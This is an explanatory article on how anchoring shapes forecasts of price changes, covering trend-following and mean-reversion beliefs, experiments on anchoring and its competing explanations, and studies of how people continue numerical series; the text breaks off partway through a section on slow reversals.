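# Anchoring in forecasts of price changes: why people expect trends to continue or prices to return

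## Price levels, price changes and the forecasts people make from them

Anchoring is the tendency of a number that a person has already seen or thought of to pull their next estimate towards it. Psychologists call the number an anchor and the resulting shift in the estimate an anchoring effect. People forecasting the price of a share, a currency or a barrel of oil have many possible anchors, such as the last price, the average of the past year, an old high or the size of the latest move. Some people use such numbers to predict that a recent move will continue, which is a trend-following belief (economists also call it extrapolation). Others expect the price to go back towards an earlier or average level, which is a mean-reversion belief. Researchers have attributed both beliefs to anchoring, so the term may describe them without explaining them. Testing this requires a few definitions and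 a way to express both beliefs on one scale.

### Levels and returns

The price level is what an asset costs at a given time, in money or in index points. The return is the change in price over a period, as a percentage of the starting price. A share that cost 106 last month and costs 110 today has a price level of 110 and a monthly return of 4/106, or about 3.8%.

The level of a share price means little on its own. A company's market value is its share price times the number of its shares. Shue and Townsend (2018) point out in *Can the Market Multiply and Divide?* that a company can easily change the price by splitting its shares. If it gives holders two new shares for each old one, a share priced at 110 falls to 55 and last month's gain of 4 becomes a gain of 2, but the return is still 3.8%. Rational investors should therefore react to news in terms of returns, though newspapers and trading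 apps often report the change in dollars.

Shareholders also receive dividends, which price changes and the major stock indices leave out. Hartzmark, Solomon and Cohen (2021), in *Reconsidering Returns*, found that investors extrapolate these indices, rather than returns including dividends, when they form expectations for the year. For a price forecast, the right meaning of "return" is the price change alone.

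Anyone who knows today's price can convert a price forecast into a return forecast and back. If a share costs 110, a forecast of 112 is a forecast of a 1.8% return. Glaser, Iliewa and Weber (2016), in *Thinking about Prices versus Thinking about Returns in Financial Markets*, asked some people for a price one month ahead and others for the return over that month. Both groups had to give a middle value, with the outcome equally likely to fall above or below it. The answers can therefore be compared directly, because someone who sees an even chance of a price above 112 should also see an even chance of a return above 1.8%. The two questions should have produced equivalent forecasts, but the people asked for returns gave higher ones.

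### Random walks and autocorrelation

A random walk is a series whose past changes carry no information about its next change. For example, a series might start at 100 and each day rise by 1 if a coin lands heads or fall by 1 if it lands tails. If the first five tosses are heads, the series reaches 105, and the best forecast for the next day is also 105, because 104 and 106 are equally likely. Neither the run of heads nor the distance from 100 helps predict the next change. Some random walks have a drift, meaning that the average step is not zero. The best forecast is then the last value plus the average step.

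Exchange rates come close to this. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, examined the daily rate between the dollar and the euro from January 1999 to August 2009. The average daily change was under a hundredth of a cent, while the standard deviation (the typical size of a daily move) was about three-quarters of a cent, and past changes were no use in predicting later ones. His forecast for the following four weeks was a flat line at the last value, 1.418. He still expected the rate to move, and his 95% range widened to between 1.350 and 1.486 by the end of the four weeks. Because computer-generated random walks almost always contain interesting-looking patterns, as Nau warns, a clear trend on a chart is weak evidence that the trend will continue.

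Autocorrelation is the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. It is easy to confuse the autocorrelation of prices with that of price changes. Prices nearly always have high autocorrelation because today's price is close to yesterday's. This is true even of the coin-toss series, whose changes have no autocorrelation. Someone deciding whether to bet on a trend needs the autocorrelation of returns. A price that goes 100, 102, 104, 106, 104, 102, 100 ends where it began, but its changes have positive autocorrelation because rises mostly follow rises and falls mostly follow falls. A price that goes 100, 104, 101, 105, 102, 106 ends higher, but its changes have negative autocorrelation because rises and falls alternate.

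*Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) reports an autocorrelation of 0.30 in the weekly returns of an equally weighted index of US shares, over 1,216 weeks from 1962 to 1985. After a week with a return 2 percentage points above average, the expected return for the next week was roughly 0.6 points higher than usual. That is a large effect for a stock market, although Lo and MacKinlay attributed the departure from a random walk largely to small companies.

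### Two weights for two beliefs

Both beliefs fit into one line:

**forecast = last price + *b* × (last change) − *a* × (last price − reference level)**

The weight *b* measures how much of the last change the forecaster expects to see again. The weight *a* measures how much of the gap between the last price and a reference level the forecaster expects to close. The reference level might be a long-run average, an estimate of what the asset is worth, or a price the forecaster happens to remember. If the last price is 110, the previous price was 106 and the reference level is 100, then the last change is 4 and the gap is 10.

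| Weights | Calculation | Forecast | Return forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *b* = 0, *a* = 0 | 110 | 110 | 0% |
| *b* = 0.5, *a* = 0 | 110 + 2 | 112 | +1.8% |
| *b* = 0, *a* = 0.3 | 110 − 3 | 107 | −2.7% |
| *b* = 0.5, *a* = 0.3 | 110 + 2 − 3 | 109 | −0.9% |

A forecaster who repeats the last price expects no change, which is the correct forecast for a random walk without drift. The forecaster in the last row believes both that the trend will continue and that the price will return to 100, and predicts a fall only because the second belief has the larger effect at these prices. If the last price had been 104, up from 100, the same two weights would have given a forecast of 104.8, a rise.

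The coefficient *b* can also be negative. This differs from mean reversion, although people call both a "reversal". With *b* = −0.5 and *a* = 0, the forecaster expects half of the last price change to reverse and predicts 108, close to the 107 in the table. But if the price has risen from 90 to 94 and the reference level is still 100, the same forecaster predicts a fall to 92, while one who expects three-tenths of the gap to the reference level to close predicts a rise to 95.8.

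Economists who study forecasting in laboratory markets use a very similar rule. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) use one to compare human participants with language models. Their version adds a term for the person's own previous forecast, and its reference level is 60, the price at which their market would stay if everybody forecast it. According to earlier experiments they cite, a rule this simple describes the behaviour of many human participants.

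The formula describes people's forecasts but doesn't explain how they arrive at them. One person might forecast 112 by starting at the last price, 110, and adding half of the last change. Another might start by assuming that the whole move will repeat, which gives 114, and then lose confidence and subtract 2. Both have *b* = 0.5. Similarly, a forecast of 107 could come from someone who starts at 110 and moves down by 3, or from someone who starts at 100 and moves up by 7. Because different starting points can produce the same weights, estimating the weights isn't enough to show that anyone anchored on anything.

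Anchoring alone does not determine whether a forecast will be too high or too low. In the standard account, people start from an anchor and adjust too little, so their forecasts end up on the anchor's side of the right answer. Suppose the best possible forecast is 109. Someone who starts at the last price, 110, will forecast too high, and someone who starts at the old level, 100, will forecast too low. Someone who anchors on the last return, 3.8%, starts at about 114 and will also forecast too high, probably by more.

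The literature contains errors of both kinds. People who continue a series of numbers tend to forecast too low when it has been rising and too high when it has been falling, which is called trend damping. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Tsaneva-Atanasova, Kusev and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual model, in which people anchor on the average of recent values and adjust too little. If the series runs 102, 106, 110, the average is 106 and the trend points to 114. A person who adjusts three-quarters of the way from 106 to 114 forecasts 112, which is too low. Yet *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2012) uses the same heuristic to model laboratory markets in which prices rose faster and faster. Traders anchor on the price in one of its models and on the return in the other, and both models can generate growth faster than any constant percentage rate. Researchers can therefore use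 anchoring to predict forecasts only if they specify the anchor in advance.

### When a belief is a mistake

Forecasts are biased when their errors are systematic, meaning that somebody could have predicted the errors from information the forecaster already had. A forecast can be wrong without being biased. Nau's flat line for the euro was almost certain to miss the exact rate four weeks later, but it was still the best forecast the past data allowed. Finding bias requires comparing the forecasts with how the series behaves. Any nonzero *b* or *a* is a mistake for the coin-toss series, but *a* = 0 is a mistake for a series that closes three-tenths of its gap each month.

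This comparison is cleanest when researchers generate the series themselves. In *Overreaction and Working Memory*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020) generated series in which each value keeps a fixed share of the previous value's distance from the long-run average, plus random noise. They call this share the persistence. At a persistence of 1 the series is a random walk, and at 0 each value is drawn independently around the average. In the notation above, *b* is zero and *a* is 1 minus the persistence. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six levels of persistence, showed them 40 past values and then collected their forecasts for 40 rounds. They used the forecasts to calculate the persistence that participants seemed to assume, and compared it with the true persistence.

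For the random walk, the persistence implied by the forecasts was close to the true persistence. For the fresh draws, the true persistence was 0 and the forecasts implied about 0.4. In the earlier example, where the latest value is 110 and the average is 100, the right forecast would be 100, but a typical participant would say 104. This participant is right to expect a fall but gives too much weight to the latest value, an error Afrouzi and colleagues call overreaction. Anyone who looked only at the direction of the forecast would call it a mean-reversion belief and might suspect the opposite error, that the participant was too attached to the average.

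Outside the laboratory, researchers don't know the true persistence of a series, what information the forecasters had, or whether they were trying to be accurate (an analyst may have other reasons to publish a high number). One workaround is to check whether outcomes tend to fall below forecasts that were revised upwards, which would be a sign of overreaction. Afrouzi and colleagues consider this test unreliable for series with low persistence, because sensible forecasters hardly revise their forecasts of such series, which leaves little variation in revisions to estimate from.

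Markets give both beliefs some support. In *Time Series Momentum*, Moskowitz, Ooi and Pedersen (2012) studied 58 futures contracts on stock indices, currencies, commodities and bonds, and found that returns persist for one to twelve months and then partly reverse. For individual shares, Jegadeesh, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *Short-Term Reversals and Longer-Term Momentum around the World* that returns reverse at first, and that reversal slowly gives way to continuation as the horizon lengthens. So a person can expect a rise to continue for several months and to fade over the next five years without contradiction, and neither expectation is wrong by definition.

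It is harder to say how much the data justify either belief. Poterba and Summers (1988), in *Mean Reversion in Stock Prices*, used US returns going back to 1871 and data from 17 other countries. They also found continuation over short periods and reversal over long ones, but could not reject a random walk at the usual level of statistical confidence. Their simulations showed why. Even when three-quarters of the variation in returns came from temporary price movements and the test had 60 years of monthly data, the most powerful test available failed to detect the pattern about three times in four. The failure to reject a random walk is therefore weak evidence that investors who expect a reversal are wrong.

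The more precise estimates are very small. Safari and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Trends and Reversion in Financial Markets*, pooled 30 years of daily prices from 24 futures markets, with trends measured over ten horizons and their strength expressed in standard deviations. They estimate that a trend of strength 1 raises the next day's expected return by less than one-hundredth of that return's standard deviation. The effect disappears at a strength of about 1.4, and stronger trends tend to reverse. In monthly data going back centuries, weak trends persist at horizons of up to about two years and revert at longer ones.

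Safari and Schmidhuber also find that trends have become less persistent since the 1990s, perhaps because so much money is now invested in following them. *Momentum Investing* (CFA Institute, 2025) argues more confidently that continuation has lasted, citing more than 150 years of data, but it studies the gap in returns between portfolios, not the trend of a single market. On either reading, the evidence for continuation supports a *b* slightly above zero at some horizons, which is too small to justify forecasting a second month of 3.8% after the first.

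## How a number in view pulls an estimate towards it

The idea that people start from a number and adjust too little became well known through a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They spun a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel showed 10 and 45% when it showed 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

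Their second experiment used no outside anchor. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one, while the correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that students multiplied the first few numbers and then guessed upwards from there. After three numbers, the first group would have reached 336 and the second only 6, and both groups then adjusted upwards far too little.

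The multiplication task is closer to a price forecast than the wheel is, since the students produced their own starting point and it was related to the answer. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, point out that the first few multiplications are relevant information, and that the gap between the groups shows only that people gave them too much weight. They also warn that researchers use "anchoring" for an experimental procedure, for the shift in people's estimates and for the mental process behind the shift. The wheel demonstrated the shift, but psychologists still dispute whether people start at the number and move away from it.

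### The anchoring index

To compare the shift across questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a measure that others call the anchoring index:

**anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)**

The index is 0 if the anchors make no difference and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel of fortune it is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36, so each extra point on the wheel raised the typical estimate by about a third of a point.

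Jacowitz and Kahneman based their anchors on people's own estimates instead of spinning a wheel. They first asked 53 students to estimate 15 quantities without an anchor, according to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), a collection of reconstructed psychology experiments. The 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers became the low and high anchors for 103 other students, so every anchor fell within the range of estimates people gave without one. *Fooling with facts* (2019), an online forecasting experiment that used the same measure, reports that their average anchoring index was 0.49.

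The index varies widely between questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey dataset covering more than 2,000 people, includes a version of the United Nations question that asks for the number of African members. The mean estimate was 26.4 after an anchor of 12 and 48.2 after an anchor of 65, which gives an index of 0.41 using means instead of medians. For the height of the tallest redwood, the mean estimate was 165 feet after an anchor of 85 feet and 839 feet after an anchor of 1,000 feet, which gives an index of 0.74.

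Researchers who have only one anchor can measure from the estimates of a control group that saw none. *Cognitive Biases of Consumers' Risk Perception of Foodborne Diseases in China* gives this version, which divides the distance between the anchored and unanchored medians by the distance between the anchor and the unanchored median. Rearranged, it is a weighted average:

**anchored estimate = *w* × anchor + (1 − *w*) × unanchored estimate**

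Here *w* is the index. If people would have estimated 40 without an anchor and they say 50 after an anchor of 80, then *w* is 0.25. Like the weights *a* and *b* in the forecasting formula, *w* describes the answers but doesn't explain them. It can also mislead when the anchors are extreme, because a low index can go with a large shift. Chapman and Johnson asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket, after an anchor of up to 28 times the ticket's expected winnings. Even the largest anchors raised the prices, but by a smaller proportion of the anchor.

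### Four explanations

**Insufficient adjustment.** Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich turned Tversky and Kahneman's suggestion into a sequence of steps. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer, moves away from it if it isn't, checks again, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. For example, most people know that water freezes at 0°C and that vodka needs to be colder. Suppose someone estimating vodka's freezing point would accept anything between −10°C and −40°C. If they start at 0°C and go down five degrees at a time, they stop at −10°C, although −25°C, the middle of the range, would be a more sensible guess. Epley and Gilovich (2006) reported in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that people tend to stop at the first plausible value unless they are willing and able to look for a better one.

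This explanation predicts more anchoring when the range of plausible values is wide, and when people are tired, distracted or in a hurry. It also predicts that people will not adjust from an anchor inside the range. For anchors outside the range, greater distance should eventually stop mattering, because people will end up at the same edge of the range. Two studies fit this last prediction. When Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler asked people when Albert Einstein first visited the United States, anchors of 1215 and 1992 had effects no larger than anchors of 1905 and 1939. In *Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, Teovanović (2019) set anchors at several distances from people's own first estimates, and the effect grew with distance but levelled off between 60% and 80%.

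People may also stop adjusting too early because a large adjustment feels extreme. In *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), Lewis, Gaertig and Simmons used the last digit of each participant's phone number to vary how extreme an adjustment seemed. Participants could see that the digit was random, so they had no reason to treat it as a hint about the answer.

**Selective accessibility.** Strack and Mussweiler proposed that the anchor changes what people think about. To decide whether a share will be above or below 150 next year, an investor might imagine it at 150 and recall facts that fit, such as a promising product or rising sales. Those facts are still fresh when the investor gives an estimate, so the estimate comes out too high because the investor has become more optimistic, without any adjustment from the anchor.

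If this is right, the meaning of the anchor should matter as well as its size. Strack and Mussweiler gave people an anchor in metres for either the height or the width of the Brandenburg Gate, then asked them to estimate one of the two. The anchor had a much stronger effect when it described the same dimension as the question. But in an experiment by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, which Chapman and Johnson also review, people compared an anchor with the number of doctors in the phone book, then estimated the number of countries in the United Nations. Thinking about local doctors can hardly have helped anyone think of countries, yet the anchor still affected the estimates, and its effect was not significantly smaller than when people had compared it with the number of countries.

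Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested that anchoring works through **scale distortion**, in which an anchor changes the number people use to express a judgment but not the judgment itself. 300 metres sounds short to someone who has thought about 800 metres, so they give a larger number for the height of the Eiffel Tower even though their mental picture of it hasn't changed. If so, it shouldn't matter what the anchor originally described. In one of their experiments, an anchor had a similar effect on estimates of a camera's price whether people had compared the anchor with the price of a camera or of a GPS device.

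An investor whose scale had shifted would write down a higher price for next month without expecting the share to do any better, and so would have no new reason to buy it. The forecast would then be poor evidence of what the investor believed.

Scale distortion should be short-lived, however, because the next number on the same scale should replace the anchor. *Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this with 512 people. For each of 13 objects, participants generated a random number between 1 and 1,000 on an imitation slot machine and said whether the object's size in metres was larger or smaller. They estimated the sizes only after all 13 comparisons, in the same order, so twelve other questions came between each anchor and its estimate. Estimates were still about 234 metres higher at the highest possible anchor than at the lowest, an index of 0.23. The anchor for the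 preceding object had no clear effect. Bahník acknowledges that scale distortion could explain the lasting effect if people recalled each anchor, but the simple version of the theory predicts that the effect would disappear.

**Resource rationality.** The cognitive scientist Falk Lieder and his co-authors accept that people adjust too little but deny that this is a mistake. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) modelled estimation as a random search. A person starts at some value, considers small changes in either direction, and favours those that fit better with what they know. After enough steps the starting point no longer matters, but each step takes time, and the person can reach a reasonably good answer well before then.

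It can be sensible to stop adjusting an estimate before it reaches the best answer. As a simplified example, suppose the starting value is 20 units from the best answer and each step, on average, closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The first step removes 4 units of error, the second 3.2, the third 2.6, the fourth 2.0 and the fifth 1.6. Someone who considers a step worthwhile only if it removes at least 2 units should stop after the fourth, when the estimate is still about 8 units off, on the anchor's side. Someone whose time is worth more should stop earlier, and would then show a larger anchoring effect. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested this and concluded that people vary the number of adjustments they make to achieve a nearly optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy.

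### Testing the explanations

The anchoring effect is well established. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten collected 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. They found an average Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations, of 0.825 (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If estimates follow a bell curve, this means that about four in five people who see the high anchor give a larger number than the average person who sees the low one. Schley and Weingarten also found extensive publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it.

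The size of the effect varies between studies, and around 94% of that variation reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Effects were weaker or absent for incidental anchors (numbers that people see but don't compare with the answer), for anchors from a different dimension, and for random numbers. The wheel of fortune is therefore a relatively weak kind of anchor. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides found much the same in 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept for it. The overall effect was moderate and smaller than in the early studies, and it was stronger when the anchor was not random. Part of the average effect may therefore come from people who treat the anchor as a clue, which would be reasonable in many of the experiments.

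A meta-analysis has trouble separating causes, because studies that use random anchors may differ from the rest in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoids this problem with an experiment on 1,968 people, which was preregistered (the researchers set their hypotheses and methods before collecting data). Anchors had a larger effect when they were more extreme or when participants were under cognitive load (busy with a second mental task), and a smaller effect when they were less informative about the answer. Putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little or no difference, and neither did telling people in which direction the answer lay.

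The researchers concluded that their results fit best with anchoring and adjustment and with noise accounts, in which an anchor has more influence when people have only a vague sense of the quantity. The results fit less well with selective accessibility. The finding on cognitive load most directly supports adjustment, since a distracted person should stop adjusting sooner. The finding on diagnostic anchors is harder to attribute to any one theory, because how informative an anchor is should matter to someone who treats it as evidence but not to someone who uses it only as a starting point.

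Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, reached a less favourable verdict on adjustment. They wrote down a formal version in which people move away from the anchor in equal steps, with a fixed pause before each one, until they have taken a certain number of steps. For example, someone who takes six steps of 50 kilometres, one every two seconds, will have moved 100 kilometres after five seconds and 300 after twelve. Interrupting this person at five seconds should leave the estimate 200 kilometres closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues looked for such an effect in four preregistered studies with 898 people in total:

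| Task | People | Time limit | Anchoring effect | Effect of time pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes for 30 questions, or none | Large | None found |
| Distances between cities, marked on a line | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds per question | Reversed | None found |
| Number of letters in a grid, from two possible answers | 60 | 1 second, or none | None found | None found |
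| Three questions from Jacowitz and Kahneman | 368 | 7 seconds per question, or none | Large | None found |

Pooling the four studies gave a correlation of 0.02 between time pressure and the strength of anchoring (confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086). Röseler and colleagues concluded that the current version of the insufficient adjustment model is wrong.

Their evidence is weaker than the total of 898 suggests. Time pressure can strengthen anchoring only where anchoring occurs, and the usual effect appeared only with the rivers and with the Jacowitz and Kahneman questions. (In the city study people overshot, so high anchors led to lower estimates.) The river study was also a weak test, because the time limit may not have made people answer any faster. People with no limit typically took 266 seconds over 30 questions, or about 9 seconds each. Those with the limit took 124 seconds, but most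 of them got through only 12 to 17 questions, or 7 to 10 seconds each.

The last study is a good one. The time limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, and the anchors had a strong effect in both groups, with no sign of a stronger effect in the group under pressure. The researchers did exclude 52 people who missed the deadline, who may have been the slowest adjusters. Even so, if people adjusted one step at a time over several seconds, some difference between the groups should have been visible.

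The two projects disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cognitive load and time pressure are different treatments, and people in a hurry might take the same steps faster. The metastudy compared how well several theories fit a whole set of results, and did not observe anyone adjusting. Röseler and colleagues tested a single prediction of one exact model. Both findings could hold if people search back and forth around the anchor and end up closer to it when they are unsure or distracted, without moving steadily away from it over time. Röseler and colleagues favour a model of this kind, and still consider adjustment the most promising approach. Their last study is also a problem for the resource-rational account, unless people had already taken all the steps worth taking within about four seconds. They discount the time-cost experiments of Lieder and his co-authors because the task was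 so unlike the usual ones.

The effect of cognitive load on anchoring is less certain than the metastudy alone suggests. Röseler (2024) reports three replications of well-known studies, with 657 people, which found no evidence that load changed the size of the anchoring effect, whether people generated the anchors themselves or the experimenter provided them. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* reports that people woken at night did not anchor more strongly, although they should have been poor at effortful adjustment. The metastudy is much larger and could have detected an effect that these experiments were too small to find, but such an effect is probably modest.

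The evidence for selective accessibility is weaker. Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified, citing two failed tests, and the metastudy also counts against it. Yet it easily explains the result after the long delay in Bahník's experiment, which adjustment can explain only if people remembered 13 random numbers. Loose versions of adjustment currently seem to have the best support, though none of the four explanations appears to cover every result.

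### Incentives, warnings and knowledge

Paying people to be accurate should reduce anchoring if it comes from laziness, but incentives seem to have little or no effect. Chapman and Johnson counted three experiments in which incentives had no effect and one in which the effect was marginal. In Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, incentives were associated with smaller anchoring effects, but in the metastudy, which assigned incentives at random, they made little or no difference. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier paper that combined the two projects, notes the disagreement. The randomised result deserves more weight, and it matches the studies of buying and selling prices, where incentives had no discernible effect. The prospect of making money is therefore unlikely to protect investors from anchoring.

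Simple warnings do little to reduce anchoring. In the experiments Chapman and Johnson reviewed, people told to resist the anchor still moved towards it, and most participants denied that it had influenced them. But the metastudy found that debiasing reduced the effect, so some interventions seem to help. People who considered themselves more knowledgeable about the subject also anchored less. That fits the idea of a plausible range, since someone who knows more has a narrower range of plausible answers and can't stop as far from the right one.

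The anchoring effect doesn't show that some people are naturally more prone to it than others. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined 41 studies with 9,825 participants who each answered several anchoring questions. A person's susceptibility on one question correlated with their susceptibility on another at only about 0.13 on average. Because these measurements are so unreliable, a researcher can't use a short general-knowledge quiz to find out which investors will anchor on an old share price.

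### When the anchor is a past price

Most of these experiments use a number that has no bearing on the answer, or that the experimenter at least picked without regard to it. Any influence of a random number is an error, so the experiments are easy to interpret. Past prices, however, carry information about future prices. Chapman and Johnson give the example of someone valuing an inherited antique chair, who remembers what a dealer charged for a similar one in slightly better condition. Starting from that price and taking something off makes sense. But the estimate will be too high if the remembered chair was worth thousands more because its designer had signed it, and the owner doesn't take enough off for the missing signature.

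People also seem to give informative anchors more weight. In *Fooling with facts*, participants forecast quantities such as temperatures and dollar amounts after reading hints that usually included a past value of the same quantity. The average anchoring index was 0.61, compared with 0.49 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants were different, but the forecasting experiment is much closer to price forecasting than the wheel of fortune experiment is.

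For the share that rose from 106 to 110, the starting point decided whether an anchored forecast was too high or too low. On Epley and Gilovich's account, it can also decide whether the forecaster expects a rise or a fall. Suppose three people have the same information and all think anything from 105 to 115 is plausible for next month. Each adjusts from a starting number only until it reaches that range. Someone who starts at the old level of 100 stops at 105, and so expects a fall. Someone who starts at 110 forecasts no change. Someone who assumes that the last rise will repeat starts at 114 and stays there, expecting a further rise.

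The better a past price predicts, the more weight it should get. Suppose an analyst has studied a company's accounts and expects its share price to be 120 next month, with a typical error of 10. The current price is 110, which has a typical error of 5 as a forecast of next month's price. If the two errors are independent, the best combination weights each number by the inverse of its squared error. This gives the current price a weight of 0.8 and produces a forecast of 112. That forecast is unbiased, but an observer who compared it with the analyst's original 120 would calculate an anchoring index of 0.8, more than twice the figure for the wheel of fortune. To tell whether the analyst had given the current price too much or too little weight, the observer would need to measure how accurate both numbers had been in the past.

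## How people continue a series of numbers

In experiments on judgmental forecasting, people look at a series of numbers, usually on a chart, and mark where they think the next values will fall. The series is their only source of anchors. Researchers usually generate the series themselves, so they know the best forecast.

Psychologists have found three starting points that people use when they forecast the next number in a series: the last value, the long-run mean and the last change. People who put weight on the mean expect values to return to it, while those who put weight on the last change expect the trend to continue. If people choose among these starting points in a predictable way, anchoring could help explain when they hold each expectation.

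### Averaging, or adding the last change

In 1993 Fergus Bolger and Nigel Harvey published three experiments in which people used different rules for different series. When a series had no trend, people took a weighted average of its long-run mean and its last value. When it had a trend and each value depended little on the one before, they started at the last value and added part of the last change. Theocharis and Harvey (2015), in *Order effects in judgmental forecasting*, describe this second rule as anchoring on the last value and adjusting by a proportion of the last change. This proportion is the weight *b* in the forecasting formula.

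When a series had a trend and each value depended strongly on the one before, the last change predicted the next one less well. People then went back to averaging the last value and the long-run mean, and adjusted separately for the trend. For example, with a long-run mean of 100, a last value of 110 and a weight of 0.8 on the last value, the average is 108. Adding 3 for the trend gives a forecast of 111.

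People therefore chose a rule that suited the series, which is more sensible than we would expect from the wheel of fortune experiment. They were worse at judging how much to adjust, because they overestimated the dependence between neighbouring values and underestimated the trend. Paul Andreassen argued that the choice of rule also depends on whether people are attending to levels or to changes, and someone who believes in streaks might add the last change without anchoring.

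The averaging rule can make forecasts too high or too low. Suppose a series has a mean of 50 and a last value of 70. If each value keeps 20% of the previous value's distance from the mean, the best forecast is 54. If each value keeps 80%, the best forecast is 66. A person who always gives the last value a weight of 0.6 and the mean a weight of 0.4 will forecast 62 both times, which is too high for the first series and too low for the second.

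Anchoring with too little adjustment instead predicts errors in the same direction for both series. Someone who starts at 70 and goes three-quarters of the way to the best forecast will say 58 for the first series and 67 for the second, both too high. Starting at the mean and adjusting by the same fraction gives 53 and 62, both too low. Researchers can therefore learn something about the starting point by varying the persistence of the series (the share of the previous value's distance from the mean that each value keeps) and checking whether the errors change sign.

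### How forecasts respond to persistence

The errors do change sign in *Demand forecasting behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011), where participants reacted too strongly to forecast errors in relatively stable environments and too weakly in relatively unstable ones. A missed forecast is mostly bad luck and deserves little response when demand for a product is stable, but it is better evidence of future demand when demand itself keeps shifting. People who responded in much the same way to misses in both environments would make these errors, as would the person who always forecasts 62.

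Other experiments have found errors mostly in one direction. In Reimers and Harvey's *Sensitivity to autocorrelation in judgmental time series forecasting* (2011), participants forecast from 12 series with different degrees of autocorrelation. The autocorrelation was in the values themselves, which correspond to price levels, not returns. People responded to the differences between the series, but they forecast as if even uncorrelated values depended on each other. Participants who saw only one series made the same mistake, so it did not come from confusing one series with another. The experiments had 2,434 participants in total, who saw 50 past values before forecasting.

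*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021), a later version of their paper on working memory, gives precise estimates for six levels of persistence. Its main experiment had 207 participants, who earned more for accurate forecasts. The table applies the estimates to a series with a mean of 50 and a last value of 70.

| True persistence | Persistence implied by forecasts | Best forecast | Typical forecast |
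| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.45 | 50 | 59.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 54 | 62.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 58 | 65.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 62 | 67.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 66 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 70 | 69.8 |

Participants gave the last value more weight when it was a better guide to the next one. But in every series except the random walk, their forecasts stayed too close to the last value, moving only 38% to 55% of the way from it to the best forecast. This is consistent with anchoring on the last value and adjusting too little, and is evidence against the long-run mean as the usual anchor.

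At least two other explanations fit the table equally well. Reimers and Harvey suggest that past experience leads people to expect neighbouring values to be related, and that they only partly revise this expectation when they see a new series. Afrouzi and colleagues propose that people misjudge the long-run mean because looking back over old values takes effort, so they let the latest value influence their estimate. For the series with a persistence of 0.2, a forecast of 62 could come from someone who knows that the mean is 50 but thinks the persistence is 0.6, or from someone who judges the persistence correctly but thinks the mean is 60.

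Forecasts further ahead help to separate these explanations. Ten periods ahead, the person with the wrong persistence would forecast about 50.1, because even a persistence of 0.6 leaves almost none of the original distance by then. The person with the wrong mean would still forecast 60. When Afrouzi and colleagues asked for forecasts two, five and ten periods ahead, the overreaction grew stronger with the horizon, so a mistaken belief about persistence can't be the whole explanation. Under-adjustment would also fit this result, because someone who starts at 70 and goes halfway to the right answer of 50 forecasts 60 too.

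Afrouzi and colleagues also tried to draw attention away from the last value. Some participants saw a red line at the true long-run mean, and before each forecast, others had to click on the value from ten periods earlier. In the ordinary version of the task, people forecast about 1.5 units too high for every 10 units the last value was above the mean. The red line reduced this error to about 0.3 units and the click to about zero. For forecasts two periods ahead, the red line removed the error entirely, but the click removed about half of it, and that reduction was only marginally significant.

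The click is the more informative treatment because it gave people no new information. The old value was already on the screen, whereas the red line showed people a mean that they would otherwise have had to estimate. Clicking on the old value still changed the forecasts, which suggests that the last value influences forecasts partly because people pay attention to it. The result doesn't show whether people adjust from the last value or use it to estimate the mean.

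The researchers ran the experiment with 204 engineering and computer science students at MIT and told about half of them the type of formula that generated the numbers, but not the mean or the persistence. These students overreacted as much as the others, who knew only that the process was random and stable.

People also showed no sign of following trends in these series. When Afrouzi and colleagues fitted a rule containing the last value and the last change, the weight on the last change was negative.

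### Slow reversals

In all of these series the pull towards the mean begins at once, but other series continue in one direction before they reverse. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *What Goes Up Must Come Down?*, generated series in which every shock first grew by half and then shrank to half its original size. An unexpected price rise of 10, for example, would grow to 15 and then settle at 5. This took 10 periods in the series given to 50 of the participants and 50 periods in the series given to the other 48.

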